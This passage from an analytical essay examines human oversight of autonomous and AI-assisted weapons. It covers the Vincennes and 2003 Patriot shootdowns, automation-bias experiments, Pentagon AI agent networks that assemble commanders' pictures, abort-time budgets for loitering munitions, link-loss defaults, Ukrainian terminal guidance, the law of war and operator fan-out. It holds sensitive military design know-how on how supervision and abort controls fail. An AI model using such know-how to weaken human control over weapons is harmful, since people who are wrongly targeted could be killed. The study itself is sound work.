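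Higher command could not correct the mistake. Rogers asked the regional commander for approval and received it on condition that he warn the aircraft first. But the regional commander had no usable live data link and knew only what the Vincennes told him, so he approved the request without being able to check the information independently. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that the false account then reached Crowe, who first announced that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

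### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from the ship's system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system itself produced the wrong classification, and its crews had little information to check it against.

In March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. In April another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, after the system classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. Fox News reported that the Patriot had been tracking the aircraft by mistake.

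American and British investigators explained the loss of the Tornado differently. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command traced the misidentification to a failure of the aircraft's IFF and found that the crew had followed existing procedures without negligence. The British board of inquiry agreed that the battery was following its rules of engagement for self-defence. But Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the board did not think any single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists the contributory factors the board identified, including the Patriot's classification criteria, firing doctrine and training, aircraft routing, and airspace control.

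The British account is more useful to a commander because, if the crew followed the procedures and still killed two allies, another crew following them could do the same.

**Classification rules.** The Register (2004) quotes the minister on the "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles. Wide criteria make the system less likely to miss a real missile, but they also match more friendly aircraft, since a jet coming in to land near a battery can briefly resemble a missile heading for it. The choice resembles the one between detecting 95% and 80% of targets in the vehicle classifier, but others had made it for the Patriot's crew.

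**Missing links.** The battery was operating without a proper connection to its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) calls this "autonomous mode", which here refers to the battery's isolation, not to who selects the targets. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the problem was general. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft lacked the links to share what they detected and the ability to match one system's tracks with another's, although people assumed that they shared this information routinely. The battery also received no answer from the Tornado's IFF, probably because of a power failure. The equipment seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally, and the battery did not know that anything was wrong either.

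A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a split-second decision. A crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has a strong reason to fire before checking further, especially if it has nobody to ask.

The Register (2004) reported that the crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped identify the Tornado. The Defense Science Board found that the army had trained operators to trust the software, which ran largely automatically. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed the system to handle. In 2003, though, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

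If IFF had failed on one sortie in a hundred, friendly aircraft would have failed to answer on 410 sorties, compared with nine enemy missiles. A silent transponder would then have been very weak evidence of an enemy, even though it seemed alarming to the crew. The board's public summary does not give the true failure rate, but the board wrote that the IFF had performed very poorly, that training exercises had already shown this, and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it.

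John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent much of his career working on Patriot for the US Army, examined the system's history in *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 CNAS report. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) draws on his report and two other accounts to describe a cascade in which an automated aid made an error and an organisation that used automatic settings by default let it through. On this account, retraining one crew would have helped little while the rest of the organisation kept the same habits.

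The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But people made every important decision on the Vincennes, and the ship still shot down an airliner, so more involvement may not prevent such mistakes. It would have helped the Tornado mainly if the Patriot crew also had independent evidence, such as a flight schedule, a track from another radar or word from headquarters. The board was therefore right to ask for better links as well.

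### Displays that show a machine's reasoning

One way to help operators is to show them why a machine reached its conclusion. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. The screen showed the basic plan alone, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan and reasoning with projected outcomes and uncertainty. These three displays followed Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

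Each participant carried out eight missions with each version of the screen. In three of the eight, the agent's first choice was wrong because its data lacked something, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent. Participants performed better as the screen showed more information, and neither their response times nor their workload increased.

The result is encouraging for the munitions, but the set-up favored the display. The participants had information that the agent lacked, so they could spot what was missing from its reasoning. A Patriot crew that saw "fast, approaching, no IFF answer" next to the missile symbol would have learned that the classification rested partly on the lack of an IFF reply. The crew might then have questioned the classification, but they would still have had nobody who could answer them.

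Participants also trusted the agent more when the screen showed more information, although the agent was wrong equally often with every version. Some of that added trust was justified, since participants were also better at catching the agent's mistakes. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, and an operator under fire has less time than a laboratory volunteer to judge whether the answer is right.

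### Automation bias in nine countries

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed two forms of it in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a computer aid missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. An operator of the munitions might similarly miss a friendly radar because no warning appeared, or accept the label "enemy radar" even though a map on the desk shows an airfield there.

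Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger test with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only city dwellers.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft whose features were partly or entirely obscured. They had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others read that it was still being tested and trained.

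People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that those who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew most would fall in between. Their statistical model gives these chances of switching after advice from the AI:

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
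| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming or using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people switched. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from the AI, compared with 18% of the time for those who got every round right. Reading that the AI had been thoroughly tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points on average. It made a substantial difference only to people who already trusted AI more than most.

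The curve fits the prediction, but it measures how often people changed their minds, which is not the same as bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone close to guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. A better measure is whether people switched in the right direction. Among those who did poorly in practice, about half the switches were correct at the lowest levels of AI background and nearly 70% at the highest. This supports training more strongly than the curve does.

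Even so, the study did not assign participants their background in AI, so people who know more about it may differ in other ways. The right-hand end of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for soldiers because fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification, and they see no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently. But the army had trained the Patriot crews to trust the software, which is a reason to expect a difference.

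The experiment also differed in that participants made their own judgment before receiving advice, while a Patriot operator sees the machine's classification first. It may therefore understate how strongly a machine's classification influences a crew. A force could easily copy the experiment's procedure by having a second operator classify the raw signal before seeing the munition's classification, at least when 20 seconds are available.

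The survey also reflects public attitudes from 2023 or earlier, and the AI in it gave only one recommendation, about one aircraft. By 2026 the US military was planning AI tools that would influence much more of what commanders see.

### AI tools that build the commander's picture

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described them as an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster and keep human judgement at the centre of targeting. The same day, Bloomberg News reported that the military had approved a revision of American targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The revision describes a future role for AI in comparing data from several platforms to corroborate them, filling gaps in intelligence and speeding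 up the path from sensor to weapon.

Commanders can compare the machine's output with their own picture of events, but if AI tools assemble that picture, they may be checking one machine against another without knowing it. Suppose a munition reports a military radar with 70% confidence. One AI agent matches the report to an old entry in a database, a second turns the match into a map symbol, and a third writes "enemy radar confirmed" in the commander's summary. No agent has invented anything, but the summary leaves out the 70% confidence and the age of the database entry.

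The crew of the Vincennes did much the same. An operator announced a possible F-14, a colleague added that label to the large screen, and the captain's adviser presented the aircraft as a threat. Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. A network of agents could repeat this pattern faster and in more polished writing.

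Matching reports are much stronger evidence when their sources are independent. If three sources are each wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same database entry, they will be wrong together one time in ten, and their three reports are no better evidence than one. The commander therefore needs to see where each report came from and how old it is, not just how many sources agree.

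The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even if that is true of every strike, a tool that picks ten reports out of 500 for the commander to read determines what the commander knows when selecting a target. If the Vincennes had used such a tool, much would have depended on whether it passed on the lone remark about a commercial flight.

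The revised doctrine does tell the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. This advice is sensible, but a commander cannot act on it without knowing which outputs to doubt.

Staff could look for errors in a tool's summaries by comparing a random sample with the original reports. If 5% of the summaries misstate the reports, staff who check 20 have a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and those who check 60 have a 95% chance. They could do this in an exercise or during a quiet period in an operation, but would hardly have time in the last minute before a strike.

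The same tools could also make the picture more accurate. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that they hoped for automatic checks of planned targets against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. The Pentagon had recently begun investigating a strike that hit an Iranian elementary school next to a naval base and killed an estimated 120 children. Such a check could catch a school that appears on a public map, but it is unknown whether it would have prevented that strike.

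An agent with this job would look for conflicts in the information, whereas most tools in the Pentagon's plan are meant to combine it into one picture. On the Vincennes, it would have compared the spoken reports of a descent with the rising altitude on the ship's tapes and shown the conflict on the large screen. For the munitions, it could compare the location of each radar they detect with the positions of friendly units and civilian airfields. It would be most useful if it read the original data, because an agent that read only other agents' summaries would repeat their mistakes.

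## Stopping or changing an attack under way

Suppose the operator learns, while the four munitions are over the valley, that one is about to attack a friendly radar. The information helps only if somebody can act on it before the munition hits. The U.S. Department of Defense directive therefore requires clear procedures for operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off. The operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon system has failed.

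### Five kinds of order

"Stop" can refer to five different orders. The operator can abort one attack and let the munition keep searching. The commander can change the limits, make the munitions wait for approval, recall them, or permanently disable them. All five orders require a working data link, but their other requirements differ.

| Order | What the display must show | Time available | Who might give it | What the munition must do |
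|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort one attack | Which munition is diving, at what, and when it will hit | Seconds | Operator | Break off the dive and steer clear |
| Change the limits | Old and new limits, and which munitions have accepted the new ones | Minutes | Commander, or the operator to tighten them | Replace its settings in flight and confirm |
| Switch mode | Current mode of each munition | Seconds to minutes | Operator, towards more supervision | Hold off until a person approves |
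| Recall | Position and remaining flight time | Until it lacks the fuel to return | Commander | Find its way home with a safe warhead |
| Disable | What lies beneath it | Until shortly before impact | Commander, or the operator in an emergency | Make the warhead safe and come down |

Changing the limits during an attack can leave munitions operating under different limits. Suppose refugees appear on the road at the northern end of the valley, and the operator moves the boundary south. Three munitions confirm the change and the fourth does not. Until the fourth confirms, the operator has to assume it may still attack in the north. Widening the limits is riskier than narrowing them, because the new area may contain things nobody considered before launch. It amounts to a new authorisation, and the commander should check it as carefully as the first.

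Switching modes is easiest when the crew is next to the weapon. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended American ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly, but the operator can turn on an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft approach than a human can track. The ship's crew can see and hear much of what the gun is reacting to. An operator who switches a distant munition out of automatic mode has only a screen to go by, and may need a minute to work out what the munition was doing.

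Letting only the commander abort an attack also causes delay, because the operator has to find the commander, explain the problem and wait for an answer. A force can avoid this by letting the operator stop an attack without permission but requiring the commander's permission to resume it. However, an operator who wrongly aborts an attack on an enemy radar may expose the helicopters to it.

The munition must also distinguish genuine orders from forged ones. An enemy who could imitate the abort signal could stop attacks on their radars, so the munition has to check a code before acting on an order. But a munition with an outdated code would reject its own operator's order.

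The operator also needs confirmation that the weapon received the command. If each transmission has a 70% chance of getting through, one attempt fails 30% of the time, while three attempts all fail less than 3% of the time if the failures are unrelated. But a jammer or a ridge that blocks the first attempt will probably block the next two.

### A time budget for aborting a dive

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a munition begins its dive at a friendly radar from 1,000 metres away. The video reaches the operator two seconds late. The operator takes four seconds to notice what is happening and five to decide, and the order takes one second to reach the munition. The order therefore arrives 12 seconds after the dive begins.

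At 70 metres a second, the dive lasts about 14 seconds, so an abort order that takes 12 seconds to arrive has two seconds to spare. At 100 metres a second, the dive lasts 10 seconds, and the munition hits the radar two seconds before the order would arrive, even if the abort function works perfectly.

Even the slower dive leaves less room than it seems to, because a munition cannot turn on the spot. If it needs 200 metres to steer clear, the order has to arrive within the first 800 metres of the dive, which take 11.4 seconds at 70 metres a second. The order is then about half a second late. More generally, let D be the distance at which the dive begins, v the speed, T the total delay and r the distance the munition needs to turn away. An abort can succeed only if

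vT + r ≤ D.

If the delay is 12 seconds and the munition needs 200 metres to turn, the operator can stop this dive only at speeds up to about 67 metres a second. Faster munitions need more room to turn, so their limit is stricter than a fixed turning distance suggests.

Engineers could halve the video delay and the transmission time, but that would save only a second and a half, because the person takes nine of the 12 seconds. An alarm at the start of the dive might cut the time to notice it from four seconds to one. The total would then fall to nine seconds, which is short enough at 70 metres a second but a second too long at 100.

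A warning from the munition before it dives helps much more. With 25 seconds' warning, the operator of the faster munition has 33 seconds to stop the attack instead of eight. However, the enemy radar may switch off or move during that delay, and the attack may then fail. Before launch, a commander could set the delay by location, for instance 25 seconds near the road and none in the empty southern half of the valley.

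An operator needs time to correct a mistake, even with perfect information, but extra time does not guarantee a good decision. The captain of the Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds and still fired on an airliner.

### What the weapon does when the link fails

The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and it requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Developers of a munition with a data link must therefore decide whether it will continue, wait, return or disarm itself if the link is lost.

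If a munition is set to continue its attack after losing contact, the enemy gains nothing by jamming it, but its commander can no longer correct it. How much this matters depends mainly on how long the munition flies without contact. Suppose that a civilian vehicle parks next to the target every ten minutes on average. The chance that one arrives is about 2% in the last 12 seconds of the flight and 86% in the last 20 minutes. Navigation errors also build up over a long flight. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error along the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

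A munition that loses contact with its ground station can be set to circle until contact returns. This works well for short interruptions, such as when a ridge blocks the signal. But an enemy can keep a jammer on until the munition runs out of fuel, so the commander must also choose in advance what it does at that point. Circling also gives the enemy more time to shoot the munition down.

Some drones can return to base automatically. According to The Daily Beast's *Putin's Nightmare Deepens as New Footage Exposes Weakness*, Ukraine's Sting interceptors do so if another drone reaches the target first. Returning is harder for a munition that has lost its link, because the jammer may also have disrupted its satellite navigation. Its own side must also recognise it to avoid shooting it down. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was flying back to base without a working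 identification signal, and a munition with a dead radio would also return without one.

**Disarm.** A munition that disarms its warhead is least likely to kill the wrong people, although it can still injure someone when it falls. The enemy can defeat it with a jammer and may then collect it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators found no encryption on computer modules recovered from Russian drones in 2026. They could read the stored terrain images and the code that specified which kinds of object the drones would attack. An enemy who could read the munition's signal library in the same way could build a decoy to match it.

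The commander can set different defaults for different phases of the flight. If the munitions lose contact during the search, they could circle for five minutes and then come down on empty ground. If they lose it in the last few seconds of a dive, they could continue. The operator must know which defaults each munition carries, because the operator can't check after the link fails.

### Finish in time, stop or ask

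Under American policy, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing.

The 2012 version of the directive, which Robert Work quotes in his CNAS paper, called for weapons to "seek" input, while the 2023 version calls for them to "obtain" it. Under the old text, someone could have argued that a munition might continue its attack after requesting input and getting no reply. The new text seems to rule this out.

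*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as a person's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine performs. It describes the clause, in its 2012 form, as a classic case of direct control. That is right when the weapon asks a person for input, but when it stops the attack without asking, the control is indirect. The designers have programmed it to stop, and the commander has to trust that it will. If the data link is down, the weapon can't ask, so only indirect control is left. LOCAAS had no data link, since one would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

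The clause also doesn't require a munition to stop if it loses its link inside the valley with 40 minutes left on its clock, because it can still finish within its limits. A clock and a map are enough to enforce the limits on time and area. The "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" are harder to enforce, because the munition can comply with them only if it can detect that conditions have changed.

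### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

The war in Ukraine has made it common to have drones continue an attack if they lose contact with the pilot near the end. Small drones often lose contact just before they hit, because they drop below the pilot's radio horizon or fly into Russian jamming. Ukrainian companies responded with terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the final stretch towards a target the pilot has marked.

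CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, found that AI helped with tasks such as recognising and tracking targets, but that the systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own. The TFL-1, a widely reported module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, which also reports that the first ten test launches all hit their targets. That result is encouraging, but a module with a true hit rate of 74% would hit all ten targets about one time in 20.

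The company's chief executive told UNITED24 Media that the module made strikes two to four times more effective and raised the cost by only 10%. If "effective" means hits per drone, the cost per hit would fall by between 45% and 73%. This is a manufacturer's claim, but even half that gain would explain why units accept a drone they may be unable to call back.

By 2026 the practice had spread. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In November, Mother Jones reported that AI takes over many drones in the war for the last 500 metres.

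The ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, tested the systems of seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) adds that the pilots took their hands off the controller at lock-on. At an assumed 40 metres a second, a drone covers 500 metres in 12.5 seconds, only half a second longer than the delay in the earlier example. Even with a perfect link, a pilot who noticed a mistake after lock-on would have almost no time to correct it.

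The link is also likely to fail at that moment, which can block an order to stop the strike. The Hornet communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and the steep dive that begins the strike can make the antenna lose the satellite. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this problem with the antenna to Business Insider in August 2026, and UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором* relays his account.

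The company that owns the satellites can also affect the link. According to tv3.lt's *Dronas gali atsirasti iš niekur*, President Zelensky complained in November 2026 that Starshield, the military version of Starlink, had stopped working on anything moving faster than 161 kilometres an hour, and he called the restrictions systematic. Donald Trump and Elon Musk had denied responsibility for similar problems a month earlier. The illustrative munition dives at 252 kilometres an hour, so if its link had such a limit, no abort order could reach it during the dive.

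The ministry maintains that a human still decides to carry out each strike, and Zhluktenko says that every system now in use has a human very much in the loop. Both statements describe how an attack begins. A drone with terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous under the American definitions because a person selected its target, even if nobody can stop it after lock-on. But an operator can halt an operator-supervised weapon even though it selects its own targets. A commander therefore has to ask both whether a person selected the target and whether a person can still call off the attack.

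A lock can also shift to an object nobody selected. If the armoured vehicle passes behind a bus, the software may start tracking the bus instead. Without a link to the drone, nobody will know about the mistake until the drone hits the bus. Testers could check for this by driving similar vehicles across each other's paths during the drone's final 500 metres.

In some attacks, losing the ability to stop does little harm. During Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine sent drones hidden in lorries against Russian air bases. It reported that some lost their signal, continued along planned routes and activated their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Aircraft parked on a military airfield are unlikely to stop being military targets within a few minutes. Interceptors that attack other drones are a similar case. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes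 one whose operator selects an incoming drone with one click, after which the interceptor does the rest. The newest Russian drones can reach 600 kilometres an hour and would cover two kilometres in a 12-second delay, so there is little time for a second decision. A mistake would mainly endanger friendly or civilian aircraft, and a commander can reduce that risk by keeping them out of the area.

A few systems have used autonomy for more than terminal guidance. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

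The same newspaper investigated a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the exact point to hit. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. None of the half-dozen drones in the group gave off any radio signals. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the investigators also found no antennas for remote control. Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, although Nvidia confirmed that the photographed computers were its own.

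If there was no link, nobody could have aborted that attack. With a link and live video, a pilot might have steered around the building, but a link might not have saved anyone. The ability to cancel an attack protects civilians only if the operator is willing to use it, and these operators had deliberately sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city.

### The argument that weapons must stay stoppable

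Article 57 of Additional Protocol I covers both the planning of an attack and the attack itself. Attackers must call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they are aiming at something other than a military objective, that the law gives the target special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to the law of war, explains that the parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates and must take account of changes on the ground. The treaty binds 175 states, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but the United States signed it and never ratified it.

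The argument for stoppable weapons rests on the duty to cancel an attack if the facts change. Only someone who knows what is happening and has a connection to the weapon can cancel its attack, so a force that launches a weapon without such a person cannot comply with that duty. On this argument, the force should keep every autonomous weapon connected to an informed operator until the strike.

Read literally, the phrase "becomes apparent" means that the duty never arises if nobody is watching. A commander could then avoid the duty by arranging not to know, so supporters of the argument take it to include keeping watch. The text doesn't make clear how much monitoring this requires. It requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target beforehand, but it doesn't mention maintaining a link to the weapon afterwards.

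Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, disputes the claim that only a person can cancel an attack. He thinks the law requires a certain analysis, which either a human or a machine may perform, but he concludes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence they receive from outside or gather themselves. A munition that detected a friendly identification signal and broke off its dive would meet his test without a communications link.

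Jensen also accepts that nobody can cancel some attacks after launch, such as those using missiles or field guns, and that the duty then applies only until launch. This is consistent with his rule for autonomous weapons, despite seeming to conflict with it, if the attacks begin at different times. A gunner attacks a chosen place when the gun fires, whereas the munition in the valley arguably begins its attack on a radar only when it selects one, perhaps 50 minutes after launch. If so, there is still an attack to cancel for most of the flight.

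### Work's case for discretion

Robert Work rejects a general requirement for supervision. His fifth principle is that once a person has started a sequence of actions intended to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it without further human oversight, within the legal, operational and other limits that people have authorised. His sixth is that this meets the standard of appropriate human judgement as long as the sequence is tied directly to a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. He therefore considers supervision "discretionary, not mandatory", depending on the weapon and the circumstances.

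Work's main example is the CBU-105, whose 40 skeets would need 40 operators for an attack that takes seconds. By the figures above, none of them would have time to act. He adds that nobody has required such a standard even for unguided weapons. If supervision were compulsory, commanders might switch to unguided weapons and kill more civilians.

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target in a place without communications. Nobody can override it after launch, but a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, much as they would with existing radar-guided missiles. In an earlier paper that Jensen quotes, Horowitz and Paul Scharre trace weapons that cannot be called back, such as shells, to the first person who threw a rock in anger.

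The skeets show that supervising every weapon until impact is impractical, but not that a commander can do without any means of stopping an attack. If the dispenser had a communications link, one person could call it off while it flew to the vehicles, before it released anything. After release, the skeets search an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet for a few seconds. The valley is more than 500 times as large, and the munitions may search it for an hour.

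The comparison with shells has a similar weakness, because a shell does not search for its own target. It lands roughly where the gunner aimed it. People may walk into that area while it is in flight, but the shell will not divert to something in the next village that resembles the target. The gunner also fires one round at a time and can hold the next one. Work's own paper supports this reply, since it rates the risk of unintended engagements higher for weapons that select their own targets than for semi-autonomous ones.

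The case for keeping the ability to stop an autonomous weapon is strongest when the weapon searches for a long time in a place where circumstances may change. The CAPTOR mine searched for targets for as long as it lay on the seabed, but its location and target type left little for an operator to correct. The case is also weak for a drone that locks on to a chosen vehicle 500 metres away, because such a drone is closer to a guided shell.

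Work says that, where it is feasible and valuable, designers can add points during the sequence at which a person reviews the weapon's status and decides whether to continue, stop or change the plan. The most useful point would come after a munition has matched a radar and before it dives, when the operator could compare its position with those of friendly units and the airfield.

If the munitions need approval before each dive, an enemy jammer would prevent every attack by blocking the approvals. A commander who cannot accept the resulting risk to the helicopters could let the munitions dive without approval when the link is down, but only in a small part of the valley that staff have checked for friendly and civilian radars just before launch.

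## One commander and many weapons

A commander who launches one munition can follow it as it searches, matches a target and dives. With a hundred munitions in the air for an hour, the commander has an average of 36 seconds for each. If they all attack within one minute, that falls to 0.6 seconds. The commander can then follow only the state of the group, such as how many munitions are still searching and which part of the valley they have covered. Orders also have to be broader, such as "stop all attacks north of the river" instead of an order to one munition.

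### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively. A common formula uses the neglect time NT, for which a machine works well without attention, and the interaction time IT, which the person spends on it each time:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

If an operator can leave a munition alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds to check it, the fan-out is 10. The operator checks nine other munitions during the 90 seconds and then returns to the first.

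Olsen and Wood used a slightly different formula in *Fan-out*, a 2004 conference paper. They divided a robot's activity time, which is how long it makes progress after a command, by the interaction time. The two formulas give the same answer if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it. If it stops during each interaction, there is no "plus one" and the answer here is nine.

Olsen and Wood also found neglect time hard to measure. They first put simulated robots in random places and timed how long each ran before it reached its goal or got stuck. This overestimated neglect time, because real users intervened early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot. A careful weapons operator would probably do the same, so a manufacturer's figure for how long a munition can run unattended may be too high.

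The basic formula also ignores the time a machine spends waiting for its operator. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds these waits to the estimate. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not yet noticed that it needs help. In the example, adding 20 seconds of waiting to each 10-second interaction reduces the fan-out from 10 to 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, waiting reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

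The 20 seconds increases as machines are added, because waits get longer. The table applies standard queueing theory to the same example, assuming that machines need attention at random times and that interactions vary in length around an average of 10 seconds.

| Machines | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 4 seconds |
| 6 | 56% | 7 seconds |
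| 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 20 seconds |
| 12 | 92% | 31 seconds |

A 20-second wait is therefore a realistic estimate for ten machines but an overestimate for four. The formula and the table agree at about six machines.

Even these waits are averages, and weapons often need attention at the same moment for the same reason. If the enemy switches on ten radars together, ten munitions may each find a match within seconds. With 25 seconds' warning before each dive and 10 seconds for each check, the operator can finish only two checks before the dives begin. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, estimates that ten robots learning tasks such as handling a test tube would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, but it cautions that such averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. A munition in flight also keeps burning fuel while it waits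 for the operator, unlike a laboratory robot, which can pause.

Interaction time can also rise with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots in more varied situations.

Fan-out measures productivity, and its most serious omission for weapons is whether the target is the right one. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active while it was making progress towards its goal, so a munition diving on a friendly radar would count as working well and needing no attention. The formula is still useful for choosing which fleet sizes to test. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to pick fleets of 5, 10 and 15 inspection drones for a study of how pilots coped. A force could choose numbers of munitions the same way, provided the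 trial also counted the wrong attacks that operators missed.

### A swarm in a mock town

The largest field trials of one person supervising many robots came from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Teams sent cheap drones and small ground vehicles into mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. One team, led by the company Raytheon BBN, designed its system for one operator to supervise up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). Another team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), set out to show that one operator could command more than 150.

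In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the Raytheon team's commanders at the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The swarm had to search buildings, gather intelligence, and find and secure a "high-value target". Printed tags similar to QR codes stood for civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and other objects. Vehicles could disable some of the tags over Bluetooth, and some tags could disable vehicles.

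The commander could not see the town directly. A virtual-reality headset showed it as a three-dimensional model, with symbols for the vehicles and for what they had found. The commander started parts of a plan written beforehand and gave further orders such as "surveil this building". Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes.

To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these data to estimate their workload, and an estimate of 60 or more meant overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

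Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 showed overload, or about 3% (the paper gives 3.2%), and none showed too little work. Overload was much more common on the morning when the team showed the swarm to visitors. The commander launched 74 vehicles in 35 minutes, and 16% of the estimates in that period showed overload.

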